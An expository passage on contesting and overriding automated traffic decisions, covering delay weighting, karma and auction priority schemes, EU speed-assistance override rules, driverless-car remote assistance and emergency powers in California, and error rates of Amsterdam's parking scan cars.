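Suppose a pedestrian asks to cross now. Refusing would make her wait 90 seconds. Granting the request would delay 12 cars, each carrying one person, by 8 seconds each, or 96 seconds in all. If everyone's time counts equally, the system refuses, because 90 is less than 96. If the pedestrian's time counts double, her wait counts as 180 seconds and the system grants the request. Any weight above 96/90, or about 1.07, is enough for the system to grant it.

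Choosing whether the weight should be 1 or 2 is a political decision, and no sensor can show which is right. The pedestrian is standing in the rain and breathing exhaust fumes, while the drivers are dry, but one of them may be late for a hospital shift. People should be able to contest the choice when the city designs the system.

The formula contains other choices that are easier to miss:

| How the system counts delay | Cost of refusing | Cost of granting | Result |
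|---|---|---|---|
| Every person's second counts equally | 90 | 96 | Refuse |
| The pedestrian's seconds count double | 180 | 96 | Grant |
| The same, with two people in each car | 180 | 192 | Refuse |
| Equal weights, but the system squares each person's delay | 8,100 | 768 | Grant |

The last row reflects the view that one long wait is worse than many short ones. Adding up the delays makes 12 drivers losing 8 seconds each count as slightly worse than one driver losing 90, although those 12 might not notice the delay.

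A weighted total handles buses better than a ranking does, because it gives an empty bus little priority. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* describes a controller that multiplies a queue's weight by the average number of people per vehicle. In simulations, the controller significantly reduced bus travel times and barely increased delays for cars.

*Urban Priority Pass* (2025) applies the idea to individual drivers. A city would give some vehicles a pass, and each direction at a junction would then receive a score:

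b = (1 − τ)n + τe

where n is the number of vehicles, e is the number with a pass, and τ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the pass counts. At τ = 0.8, an ordinary car adds 0.2 to the score and a car with a pass adds 1, so one pass counts as much as five ordinary cars. The direction with the highest score gets the green.

On a simulated grid of nine junctions, passes reduced their holders' delays by up to 40%. The benefit shrinks as more people get a pass. If every vehicle had one, e would equal n and the score would be the number of vehicles, as it was before.

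The scheme also gives the next green to any direction that has been red for 120 seconds, whatever its score. Under a plain total, which has no such limit, a lone driver on a side street could lose every comparison for as long as traffic kept coming on the main road.

### Karma

Weights for groups, such as pedestrians or bus passengers, do not account for one person being in more of a hurry today than yesterday. If the system asked people how urgent each trip was, everyone would claim the maximum, as Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*. They cite a 1980 theorem by Hylland about one-off decisions with at least three possible outcomes. If nobody can gain by lying, and the rule for deciding never passes over an outcome that would be better for someone and worse for no one, then the rule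 amounts to picking a person at random and giving them what they want.

Most people use the same roads repeatedly, however, and "karma" schemes take advantage of this. Each person has a balance of credits that they spend to go first and earn by giving way. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, tested these rules:

- Everyone starts with the same number of credits and cannot trade them.
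- When two people want priority, each makes a secret bid of up to their whole balance.
- The higher bidder wins and pays the bid, while the loser pays nothing. Chance settles a tie.
- After each round, the system shares the payments equally among all participants, up to a maximum balance, so the total number of credits stays the same.

With only two people, it is simpler for the winner to pay the loser directly. Suppose Ana and Ben meet at the same junction every day and start with 10 credits each. On Monday, Ana is late for a hospital appointment and bids 6, while Ben is going to buy paint and bids 1. Ana goes first and pays Ben 6, which leaves her with 4 and him with 16. On Tuesday, Ben is late to collect his son and bids 7, while Ana is in no hurry and bids 1. Ben goes first and pays Ana 7, which leaves her with 11 and him with 9.

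If Ana had pretended to be in a hurry on Tuesday, she could have bid at most 4 and would still have lost. If an urgent delay counts as a loss of 5 points and an ordinary one as a loss of 1, Ana and Ben lose 2 points in total over the two days. They would have lost 6 on average if they had tossed a coin each day.

Censi, Bolognani and colleagues (2019), in *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee*, simulated 200 cars that met in pairs and paid each other in this way. When the simulated drivers cared enough about future trips, the system was almost as efficient as a central controller given the urgency of every trip. Drivers who ignored the future bid everything whenever they were in a hurry and did much worse, though still better than if a coin toss had decided who went first. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) found in simulations that sharing payments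 among everyone can be fairer and more efficient than paying the person who gave way.

Real people bid less skilfully. In an experiment by Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 400 people recruited online played 50 rounds for money in groups of 20. In each round, participants learned how many points priority was worth to them and had ten seconds to bid against an anonymous opponent. For half of the participants, priority was worth 5 points in about half of the rounds and 1 point in the rest. For the other half, it was worth 9 points in a quarter of the rounds and 1 point in the rest.

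Karma raised a typical group's score by about 5% over random allocation in the first version and 9% in the second. Every tenth of the participants except the lowest did better with karma than the same tenth did under random allocation. The lowest tenth was mostly people who had stopped responding, for whom the system bid zero. The most common mistake among the other participants was bidding too much when little was at stake. Giving people two options, bidding nothing or half their balance, worked about as well as letting them choose any number, which suggests that a simple button could be enough for bidding.

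The experiment used points on a screen and did not test people at a real roadside. The closest real example is a system in which American food banks bid credits for donated food. It increased participation, but food banks have staff who can plan their bids, while a pedestrian would have only a few seconds to decide.

### Paying for priority

The older proposal is to let people bid money. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) would give space at a junction to the vehicles that value it most. A well-designed auction can also make it best for people to bid what going first is worth to them. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. If going first is worth €6 to someone and the next bid is €4, they pay €4 whether they bid €6 or €10. Exaggerating helps them win only if the next bid is above €6, and then they pay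 more than going first is worth to them. *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions* (2020) proposes auctions for cars at the front of their lanes, in which it is also best to state one's true value of time.

Even a truthful bid depends on the bidder's income as well as their need. *Urban Priority Pass* models the value of an hour as a person's hourly wage multiplied by the urgency of the trip. A lawyer who earns $100 an hour and is in no hurry (urgency 1) values the hour at $100. A cleaner who earns $20 an hour and whose trip is four times as urgent values it at $80, so the lawyer goes first.

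The paper concludes that a market for passes would favour people in need over people with high incomes. But its market simulation leaves out the people most likely to lose, those who earn less than $15 an hour, because it assumes they do not drive to work.

Supporters of auctions can reply that the payments could go to the drivers who lose. *Urban Priority Pass* suggests dividing the money equally among drivers without a pass, so the cleaner would get some compensation for waiting. The cleaner would still arrive late, though, and might lose a job over it.

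Public opinion is another obstacle. American drivers call toll lanes "Lexus lanes". Elokda, Censi and colleagues note that the economist William Vickrey proposed congestion pricing for New York in 1952, but Manhattan introduced it only in 2025, at $9 instead of the planned $15. In *Fair Money* (2024), Riehl, Kouvelas and Makridis argue that congestion pricing discriminates against lower-income groups, and propose karma credits instead. These credits have to be non-tradable because, as *CARMA* (2022) warns, the scheme again favours travellers with high incomes if people can sell them.

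One advantage of money over karma is that it works for strangers. The contractors may visit the leisure street only once. They have earned no credits there by giving way, and if the city gave them a starting balance, they would have no reason to save any of it.

### Letting a person decide

A warden on the leisure street could respond to the contractors' request by asking whether they could wait ten minutes until the football match ends, and they might agree. People can settle requests in ways that a formula would not because they can propose options that the system did not offer.

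At a traffic light, there is no time for such a conversation. If an operator spent 30 seconds on each request, a junction with 60 requests an hour would take up half their time, and ten such junctions would need five operators. Most pedestrians would have crossed or given up before they got an answer.

The newer preemption systems that FHWA describes get round this by having a dispatcher hear the emergency call and decide how urgent it is. The traffic system then carries out that decision, tracking the responding vehicles by GPS and turning the lights green as they approach. The same arrangement could work for a patient with regular hospital appointments. An official would approve the need once, and software would apply that decision at each junction.

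Human decisions also have weaknesses. A warden may favour neighbours, or people who argue well in the local language. Recording the reason for each decision would help others notice such favouritism.

### Lies, heavy users and needs that nobody can prove

Ranks are fairly safe from false claims if there are few of them and the operator can check who qualifies. For example, a preemption system connected to dispatch software could deny priority to an ambulance that has no emergency call. A weighted total is just as hard to cheat if it uses only what sensors can count, but it is easy to cheat if people can declare their own urgency. Under a karma system, people can exaggerate their urgency, but doing so uses up karma they may need later. People can also deceive an official, but the official can grant a request now, ask for evidence later, and remove access from those who abuse it.

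Frequent use by a few people is harder to judge. Some bus systems have a lock-out, which blocks further priority for a set period after each grant, such as two minutes or three signal cycles. This limits delays on the cross street, but it applies to every bus at the signal, so a second bus may have to wait because the first received priority. Cesme and colleagues list lock-outs among the reasons why American bus priority has achieved so little.

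Karma limits how often one person can make high bids. Suppose the usual winning bid is 4 credits. Half of the participants win each round, so everyone receives about 2 credits back. Someone who starts with 9 credits and bids 6 has 5 left after one win and cannot bid 6 in the next round. Money auctions don't limit rich people in this way. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) examines a model in which the minimum bid rises with demand and has no ceiling.

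But some people make frequent requests because they need to. A man who walks with a cane may need a longer green twice a day, every day, and an equal budget would run out for him long before it did for a healthy commuter. Elokda, Censi and colleagues defend equal budgets because one person's urgency may not be comparable with another's, so fairness should mean equal opportunities over time. That is reasonable when two commuters both want to go first, but the time someone needs to cross safely should never depend on a karma balance. Karma could decide who crosses first, while everyone who crosses gets enough time, as PedPal users generally do if they ask before the light turns green.

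People without phones do best under a system that needs no request, such as one that uses sensors to include them in a weighted total or gives priority to the bus they are riding. Under karma, they would resemble the participants who stopped responding, who lost nearly every contest while their credits accumulated unused. When those participants are excluded from the results, karma made almost no group worse off than chance did. This is a fair defence of the bidding rules, but a city cannot exclude residents from its streets. An ordinary crossing button could place a standard bid for whoever presses it. Because the button could not identify the person, the city would have to supply the credits, and anyone could press it to save their own.

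*Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) also warns that auctions can leave some vehicles waiting indefinitely. One remedy is to let time spent waiting strengthen a bid, as *Metering traffic flows for perimeter control through auction-based signalling using connected vehicles* (2025) proposes. A maximum wait is simpler and also protects people who never bid.

Finally, some urgent needs leave no evidence. A woman may think that a stranger is following her and want to cross at once. No rank covers her, and a camera would show only one pedestrian among several. A warden might believe her, if there is one nearby. Karma suits her case best because she can bid all her credits without telling anyone why. In theory, people who bid sensibly will seldom run out, and empty balances reduce efficiency by less than 1%. But that figure is an average over all encounters, and she would still be unable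 to bid if she had spent her credits that morning. A city could cover such cases by giving everyone one or two requests a month that need no reason and use no credits. Some people would use theirs for minor reasons, and a few drivers would wait eight seconds longer.

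## Overriding speed assistance and driverless cars

A driver who disagrees with a car's speed assistance can override it by pressing the accelerator harder, and nobody weighs the driver's reasons against the interests of pedestrians. In a driverless car, that control lies with the company's remote staff and, under California's rules, partly with emergency crews.

### How speed assistance works

Intelligent speed assistance works out the speed limit, then either warns a driver who exceeds it or holds the car back. Before carmakers can sell a model, they have to meet the detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021, amended 2023). Every new car sold in the EU needs the system from 2024, according to *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, an article by the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group.

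The software can read road signs with a camera, look up the limit on an electronic map, receive signals from roadside equipment, or combine these. The regulation calls the result the "perceived speed limit", which may differ from the real one. When the car passes a clear, undamaged numerical sign, the software must recognise the limit within two seconds. Electronic signs count too, so the system should follow a limit that changes during the day if a sign displays it.

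To pass a test drive on public roads, the software must have the correct speed limit over 90% or more of the whole route. The minimum is 80% for each type of road taken separately: urban streets, roads outside towns, and motorways. A car could therefore have the wrong limit for a fifth of its urban distance and still pass if it did better elsewhere. The test excludes damaged or hidden signs, fog and heavy rain. If a country's default limit drops in the rain or at certain hours, the software may assume the usual one. When the software can't determine the limit for certain, the display shows a question mark beside the number.

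### Pressing the pedal, switching off and starting again

Suppose a driver is travelling at the 50 km/h limit, and the car's camera picks up a 30 sign meant for a side road. The car's response depends on which version of the speed assistance system the manufacturer has chosen.

In a car with speed control, the system begins to cut engine power within 1.5 seconds and may also brake. It can slow the car by at most 3 metres per second every second, so getting from 50 to 30 km/h takes at least 1.9 seconds. The driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder, for example if a lorry is close behind, and the car speeds up again. Manufacturers must not require drivers to push the pedal to the floor to do this, although a driver can choose that stricter setting.

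The override suspends speed control until the car's speed falls to the perceived limit or below, the driver keeps their foot completely off the accelerator for more than six seconds, or the software detects a lower limit. In this example, the next sign shows 50 and the car is doing 50, so speed control resumes automatically.

Other cars only give warnings. A light flashes within 1.5 seconds, and then a sound plays or the accelerator vibrates or stiffens. This second warning starts after six seconds if the car is just above the perceived limit, and after three if it is 30% or more above. The sound may last no more than five seconds and the pedal warning no more than 12, or 20 if the manufacturer uses a stiff pedal alone. The regulation sets these maximums to minimise "driver annoyance". Someone who holds a steady 70 in a 50 zone for half an hour hears at most five seconds of sound, because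 the warning does not start again until the speed drops below the limit or the limit falls. The driver has nothing to override and can wait for the noise to stop.

Drivers can also switch off the whole system, or just the warning or the speed control. A light stays on while the whole system is off, but it may go out after ten seconds if only part of the system is off. Some cars have a button to mute a single warning.

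The full speed assistance system comes back on each time the car starts, whatever the driver chose before. The manufacturer may make it come back on only if the driver's door has been opened, so the system may stay off when a driver turns the engine off at a level crossing and restarts it without opening the door. Switching the system back on must take no more steps than switching it off.

A driver who overrides the car's reading of the speed limit, or its response to that reading, is still bound by the actual limit and can be fined for breaking it. Drivers who think the limit itself is too low have to take that up with the road authority, which gets no record of their disagreement from the car.

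### Correcting an error or permitting speeding

A driver can press the accelerator to override speed assistance when the car has misread a sign, but also to speed past a school. The car cannot distinguish the two cases because it has only its own estimate of the limit. The table shows four drivers on a street where the true limit is 50 km/h.

| Limit the car perceives | Driver's speed | How the car classes it | What the driver is doing |
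|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | Limit observed | Driving legally |
| 30 | 50 | Limit overridden | Correcting an error |
| 50 | 70 | Limit overridden | Speeding |
| 70 | 70 | Limit observed | Speeding, with the car's approval |

The regulation requires manufacturers to report the share of driving time or distance with the system on and off, and the share in which drivers kept to or overrode the speed limit the system detected. National approval authorities must combine the figures and send them to the European Commission, starting on 7 July 2024 and then at least every six months for two years. Manufacturers must report the on and off figures separately for sounds, vibrating pedals, stiff pedals and speed control, which should show which version drivers tolerate best.

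The override figure is harder to use. Suppose a car travels 1,000 km and reads the limit too low for 50 km. A driver who keeps to the real limit may override the system for 5% of the distance. If the car reads every sign correctly but the driver speeds for 50 km, the figure is also 5%. The required figures are not broken down by type of road, so they would not show whether people override mainly on empty motorways or outside schools, where the consequences are very different. To show the effect on speeding, they would also have to be compared with measured speeds and correct limits.

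Location would distinguish most system errors from speeding. If nearly every driver overrides the system on the same 200 metres of road and then stops overriding it, the map or the camera is probably wrong there. Overrides spread along the whole road look more like speeding. But the regulation restricts the data that cars can keep or transmit about individual instances of speeding. This protects drivers from being reported by their own cars, but it also makes misread signs harder to find. A "wrong limit" button that sent the place and the perceived limit, but not the driver's speed or identity, could avoid much of this problem. Manufacturers already have to update their maps at least once a year, free of charge for the first seven years, and could use the reports in those updates.

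### How easy the override should be

The best argument for an easy override is that the software makes mistakes and the driver is responsible for the consequences. The owner's manual has to explain that the driver remains responsible for observing the real limit. It would be unreasonable to hold people responsible for their speed while forcing them to follow a limit that the software may get wrong on a tenth of the road. A car that slows suddenly on a motorway because it has applied the limit from a slip road sign also endangers the people behind it.

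Another reason to make speed control easy to override is that drivers may be more willing to keep it on. If they could override it only by flooring the accelerator, they might turn it off for the whole journey and lose its help at every later sign. Most households in the Dutch charging trial wanted an override but hardly used it, and drivers may likewise want to be able to override speed control with the accelerator but rarely do so. According to ETSC, systems that cut engine power are the most effective and the most appreciated, and drivers can override these by pressing the accelerator.

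However, a speeding override benefits the driver while other people bear most of the risk. A car has 44% more kinetic energy at 60 km/h than at 50, and a child crossing the road has no say in whether the driver presses the accelerator. The driver also loses nothing by using the override and doesn't have to give a reason. According to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026), new cars have needed emergency brakes that detect pedestrians and cyclists since 7 July 2026. These brakes may prevent some collisions, but a slower car would have more room to stop.

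An override at the pedal ends when the driver slows down, but switching the system off removes it for the whole journey, including on streets where it would have been right. When the rules were in draft, ETSC wanted switching off to take a sequence of actions so that drivers would notice how it differs from a temporary override. The final text sets no minimum number of steps, but it requires the system to come back on at every start, which is probably the stronger protection. Someone who makes 1,000 trips a year would have to switch it off 1,000 times to keep it off, and the evidence from electric cars suggests that many people will leave a default alone if changing it takes a little effort.

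Whether drivers leave speed assistance on depends on how irritating the default warning is. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) cited a 2020 study in which drivers found sounds the most annoying form of warning, and a survey by the carmakers' association, ACEA, in which drivers were 90% likely to switch off a system that used them. The survey recorded what drivers said they would do before the rules existed, and the industry had an interest in the result, so the figure does not measure what drivers do now. ETSC concluded that the law should allow only a stiffer pedal or speed control, each with a visual warning. The regulation also allows the vibrating pedal that ETSC had opposed, as well as sounds, so a manufacturer can comply by using the type of warning that drivers said they were most likely to turn off.

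On balance, a light press of the pedal seems the right way to override speed assistance, but the off switch seems too easy to use. With the pedal, the driver can override an error in the second or two available, and the override ends by itself. A driver who wants the system off for an hour could take a few more seconds to confirm it.

Any such change might not reach the smallest cars for a long time. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a new category for small electric vehicles and planned to freeze their safety standards for ten years. Carmakers had asked for this because of development costs. ETSC (2026) objects that these vehicles would mostly be driven in cities, where the people outside them are most exposed.

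### Control inside and behind a driverless car

When a car has no human driver, the controls that a driver would have through the pedal are divided among several groups. The table shows which group has each control in California, where Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, runs cars with nobody in the driver's seat.

| Group | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Summon the car, choose a destination, talk to support staff | No part in the driving |
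| Remote staff | Give the car advice, new goals or approval to proceed | Many cars for each person |
| Emergency crews | Reach remote staff quickly, have them stop or move a car, keep a fleet out of an area | Emergencies only |
| Pedestrians and residents | Report a problem, comment on proposed rules | Nobody has to respond at the time |

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a passenger as someone who "has no role in the operation" of the vehicle. A passenger may summon the car or enter a destination but does not engage the technology, monitor it or drive. People expect roughly the same role in a taxi, except that they can also tell a taxi driver to turn round.

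A communication link replaces that conversation. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a driverless car that carries passengers must let them talk to remote support if a fault or some other condition puts them or other road users in danger. Passengers can appeal to remote support, but it may be unable to do what they want. A human taxi driver might have found a way out of the incident that Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, in which vandalism of a Waymo car left its passenger "helpless and in grave danger".

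Remote staff have more control, but they mostly assist the software rather than drive the car. California distinguishes a remote driver, who steers and brakes in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives the car information or a revised goal while the software continues to drive. In a letter to the federal road safety regulator, US senator Markey (2026) describes staff who generally provide "guidance or approvals" when the software encounters a dangerous or uncertain situation.

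Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often remote assistants help their cars, and all seven refused to say. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether a car drives well because of its software or because people keep helping it. Waymo did disclose its staffing, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), with about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for some 3,000 robotaxis. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, which may be plenty on an ordinary evening when few cars need help at once.

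### The blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark and many driverless cars stopped in the road. City officials cited Waymo's data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

The staffing mattered because a blackout produces requests much faster than 70 assistants can handle them. If each stoppage had taken three minutes of an assistant's time, the stoppages would have required 80 hours of work. That would have occupied all 70 assistants for 69 minutes, even if they had handled no other requests anywhere in the world. This calculation is rough, since the three-minute figure is invented and some cars may have restarted without help.

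Emergency services also had to wait for Waymo to respond. City dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders, and in at least one case emergency personnel spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* records that Waymo apologised and attributed the delays to the surge in requests for remote assistance. Waymo and the city agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to remove disabled cars.

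An override that works on a normal day can fail when many people need it at once. This is less of a problem for speed assistance, because each driver overrides the system with their own pedal. With driverless cars, one event can stop hundreds of vehicles that all rely on the same group of people to authorise a move.

### What emergency crews can now order

California had passed a law on this before the blackout, but its main provisions did not take effect until 1 July 2026. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) requires a company that runs driverless cars to staff an emergency telephone line whenever one of them is on a public road. A person who knows the cars' situation must pick up within 30 seconds. The law makes no exception for a blackout, and the 53-minute wait would have been more than 100 times the limit.

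Each car must also have a voice device that lets emergency crews beside it reach a remote operator within 30 seconds. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the crew directs, or let a crew member move it. If the car has a steering wheel and pedals that someone inside could use to override the software, police and firefighters must have access to these controls in an emergency, and the company must train them. Driverless lorries over about 10,000 pounds still need the telephone line, but are exempt from the requirements for the voice device and access to the controls.

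A fire crew might use these powers when a driverless car blocks the entrance to a street. The crew presses the button on the car and asks the operator to reverse it. If the operator cannot get the software to do so, a firefighter can climb in and drive the car away if it has driving controls. If it has none and will not move, it remains a heavy obstacle, and priority at traffic signals would not help the crew get past it.

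An official can send an "emergency geofencing message" to make driverless cars leave or avoid a whole area. The message identifies the area by address, junction or coordinates, and gives an initial duration based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency. The official can extend the duration if necessary. Dispatchers, police officers and first responders can all send these messages once the company has given them the information they need, which it must do within 30 business days.

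Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The deadline applies only to the instruction, so the cars may take longer to leave. A car travelling at 40 km/h covers 1.3 km in two minutes, so it could be well outside the area when the message arrives and in the middle of it before the company has to act.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records comments that the wording of the department's draft went further than the law, after which the department changed the definition of an avoidance area to match the law. Yet its announcement of the rules, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), describes a stricter duty, under which any car inside the zone must leave, no others may enter, and a breach can lead to the restriction or suspension of the company's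 permit. A company that promptly instructed its cars to leave could argue that it had complied with the statute even if they stayed for another ten minutes, but that would not satisfy a fire chief who needed the area cleared.

Another possible problem with the voice device is that federal law might displace the requirement, because vehicle design is largely a federal matter, according to Inside Global Tech, a legal commentary site.

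Police can also now object after the event by issuing a notice to the company when an officer sees a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must forward the notice to the department within 72 hours. The notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the law expressly preserves the company's right to contest it.

### How often cars have blocked emergency crews

The official figures are too incomplete to give a rate. San Francisco told the state's utilities commission of three events during the December blackout in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response, but said its records could not provide a comprehensive view. Three is more likely to be too low than too high, because a crew that loses a minute getting round a stopped car has more urgent work than reporting the delay.

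The fire department also had 31 internal reports of incidents involving driverless cars by July 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). The department had been documenting incidents for years, but the article gives no start date for the total and no number of emergency calls to compare it with. A department spokesman explained that a Waymo car facing a fire engine may detect the siren and stop where it is, nose to nose with the engine. Stopping is often a cautious choice when the software is unsure what to do, but it is the wrong choice here. Firefighters could also report a blockage by scanning a code on the car, but this worked only some of the time.

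Federal officials see the problem as wider than one city. In July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) said it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* mentions cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The criticism is more credible because the agency was generally keen to remove barriers to the industry. However, the document gives no count of incidents, so it cannot show whether driverless cars obstruct crews more often than human drivers do.

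On 4 July 2026, three days after the new powers came into force, several Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of battery power and tow trucks had to clear them from the road. Neither a remote operator nor a geofencing message can move a car with a flat battery. Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, was preparing legislation that month to charge companies when their cars impede an emergency response. A charge would at least give companies a reason to prevent failures that an override can't fix.

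### People outside the car

Suppose a driverless car has stopped across a dropped kerb, and a woman in a wheelchair cannot get off the road. She is closer to the car than anyone else and knows where it should go. The law requires the voice device to serve emergency officials, but sets no deadline for answering her. She could call 911 and ask a dispatcher to intervene, but the law defines an emergency as something sudden that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential services. A blocked kerb might not meet that definition until she was in immediate danger, for example from an oncoming lorry.

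Residents have little more control over the fleet as a whole. A geofencing message can keep driverless cars away from a fire, but residents cannot send one to stop robotaxis from circling their street at night. If the department restricts or suspends a manufacturer's permit, the manufacturer can demand a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request if the suspension was immediate. These hearings are for manufacturers. The public can take part earlier, when the department drafts its regulations, because it must hold public hearings on any that concern cars without a driver.

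In 2023, the year state regulators let Waymo and its rival Cruise expand in San Francisco, opponents of driverless cars protested in the city's streets because they felt that such channels were not enough. The protests attracted a lot of attention, but nobody was obliged to respond to them, and they drew in passengers and other drivers who had not agreed to take part.

One good reason not to give bystanders the same powers as firefighters is that someone who wanted to rob or frighten a passenger could then stop the driverless car. The passenger in Barmann's report was already vulnerable. A car that any stranger could command would also be useless in a crowd.

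Giving road users a right to an answer is much less dangerous than letting them stop the car. The voice device could accept requests from anyone, while remote staff decide what to do after checking through the car's cameras whether a wheelchair user is waiting or a gang is gathering. They might reverse the car two metres, or refuse and give a reason. Staff would have to answer emergency calls first, and in another blackout the woman at the kerb would probably wait a long time. On most days she would get an answer within a minute or two, and the company would have a record that its cars stop in front of that kerb.

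## Camera enforcement and review after the decision

When a camera photographs a parked car, the driver is usually elsewhere and learns of the fine from a letter days later, whereas a woman stuck behind a driverless car can see what is blocking her. Dutch authorities based 92% of their traffic fines in 2025, almost 7 million, on a licence plate without stopping the driver, according to *Overtredingen 2025 Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften (Wahv), ofwel Wet Mulder* (2026), a table from CJIB, the national fine collection agency.

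An override button for parking fines would not make sense, even for drivers who saw the camera. Everyone who had not paid would press it, which would end paid parking. On the leisure street, by contrast, an override lets one van out and the rule then resumes. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes a grace period in Amsterdam, where drivers can still pay up to five minutes after the camera has recorded their car. After that, they have to ask a person to reconsider the decision.

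### One parking fine, from photograph to appeal

Suppose a florist stops in a paid parking bay in Amsterdam to carry flowers into a shop. A scan car, which has a human driver and cameras that photograph parked vehicles, passes her van. Software finds the number plate in the picture, reads the characters, and blurs bystanders and other plates. It then checks the National Parking Register for a payment or permit, according to *Tax enforcement*, Amsterdam's public entry on the system in the Algorithm Register. The parking register has no payment for the van.

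Errors may already have affected other drivers' cases by this point. A dent can make one plate look like another, so the fine goes to somebody who has never visited the street. A driver may have typed the wrong number into a parking app. Aichinger (2026), in *Digital unterstützte Parkraumkontrolle*, a German guide based partly on Amsterdam's experience, warns that payments from meters and apps can reach the register late. Parking companies can catch some of these cases by repeating the check at night.

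A florist has parked her van without paying, but she may not have to pay because she is unloading. The software reads her plate correctly, and an inspector at the parking company P1 then looks at the photographs (four, in Alfrink and colleagues' account) for signs of loading or of a car waiting at a traffic light, and checks the plate. An inspector who is in doubt sends a colleague to the street. But the florist is inside the shop and the van's doors are shut, so the photographs give no cause for doubt and she gets a fine.

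The city's tax office looks up the van's owner and sends the letter. The florist has six weeks to object on a website that shows her the photographs. *Contestable AI gives citizens more control over smart technology*, an opinion piece (Alfrink, 2023), partly credits Amsterdam's vocal citizens for this arrangement. The florist can add evidence the camera never recorded, such as a delivery note showing the time. If the city rejects her objection, she can go to an administrative judge, and then to a higher court. The photographs can also help the city. One official told Alfrink and colleagues about showing a judge exactly what the camera had captured, and the judge ruled in the city's favour.

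### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Amsterdam cancels most of the fines that people contest. *Zuverlässigkeit von Scan-Fahrzeugen in Amsterdam (2025)* (2026), a chart from the German transport think tank Agora Verkehrswende, gives the city's figures for 2025. The numbers of fines and objections in the table below are calculated from the chart's rounded percentages.

| | Approximate number | Share |
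|---|---|---|
| Checks by scan cars | 62 million | |
| Fines | 744,000 | 1.2% of checks |
| Objections | 132,000 | 17.7% of fines |
| Objections granted | 83,000 | 63.9% of objections |
| Granted because of a scanning error | 7,000 | 8.4% of objections granted |

It would be easy to conclude that the system is wrong almost two times out of three. But in 81.1% of the objections it granted, the city was forgiving a mistake by the driver. Errors in scanning or in interpreting the data accounted for 8.4%, errors in the permit database or in sending data for 7.6%, and other errors for 2.9%. Even if all of the "other" errors were the system's fault, the errors that objections brought to light would amount to

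0.177 × 0.639 × 0.189 = 0.021

or about 2% of fines. The 64% applies only to people who objected, and people are more likely to object when they have a good case.

The true error rate could still be well above 2%, because the city learns little about the 82.3% of fines that nobody contests. If the system had made an error in one in 20 of those, the overall rate would be about 6%.

Agora Verkehrswende's chart also puts the scan cars' reliability at 99.9% of all checks, which is misleading in the other direction. Nearly all the checks concern people who have paid, so a system can get almost every check right and still send out many wrong fines. The Dutch data protection authority explains this in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Inzet van scanauto’s voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026), a study based mainly on a survey of nine municipalities. On average, 1,000 scans led to 11 fines and two objections,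 of which the municipality granted one. The study then assumes that one more driver got a wrong fine but did not object. Two errors in 1,000 scans is only 0.2%, but two in 11 fines is 18%. The study recommends that cities try to reduce this second figure, the false discovery rate:

false discovery rate = wrong fines / (wrong fines + correct fines)

Its own result for the example is 15%, which fits its separate estimate of one fine for every 75 scans. At 370 million scans a year, that would mean about 750,000 wrong fines.

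The method is sound, but the result depends on what counts as a wrong fine. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens counts every fine cancelled after an objection as wrong, although in most of Amsterdam's cases the driver had made a mistake and the city forgave it. It also relies on an assumption about drivers who don't object. The study estimates that more than 10% of the 3 to 5 million fines issued nationally each year are unjustified, but this is closer to the share that cities would cancel if people objected than to the share the machines got wrong.

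In the parliamentary questions *Vragen van het lid Schilder (Groep Markuszower)*, Schilder (2026) asked ministers whether roughly half a million wrong fines a year pointed to a structural problem. There may be one even if the cameras work well. When some 67,000 people a year make mistakes that Amsterdam itself considers forgivable, the way people pay for parking probably needs attention.

Reversal rates also vary too much between cities to measure how well the technology works. The Dutch magazine LINDA., citing the broadcaster NOS, gives 75% for Utrecht and Rotterdam, 66% for Amsterdam and 37% for The Hague. In a letter to its council, Gemeente Rotterdam mentions 106,000 objections in 2023, of which it granted 75%. Differences in how lenient the cities are, and in who objects, are more likely explanations than differences in camera quality.

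### Phone and seat-belt cameras

The Dutch police use a camera system called MONOcam to detect drivers who are holding a phone. The photograph matters more here than in a parking check, which can compare a plate with a register, because no register records what a driver was holding.

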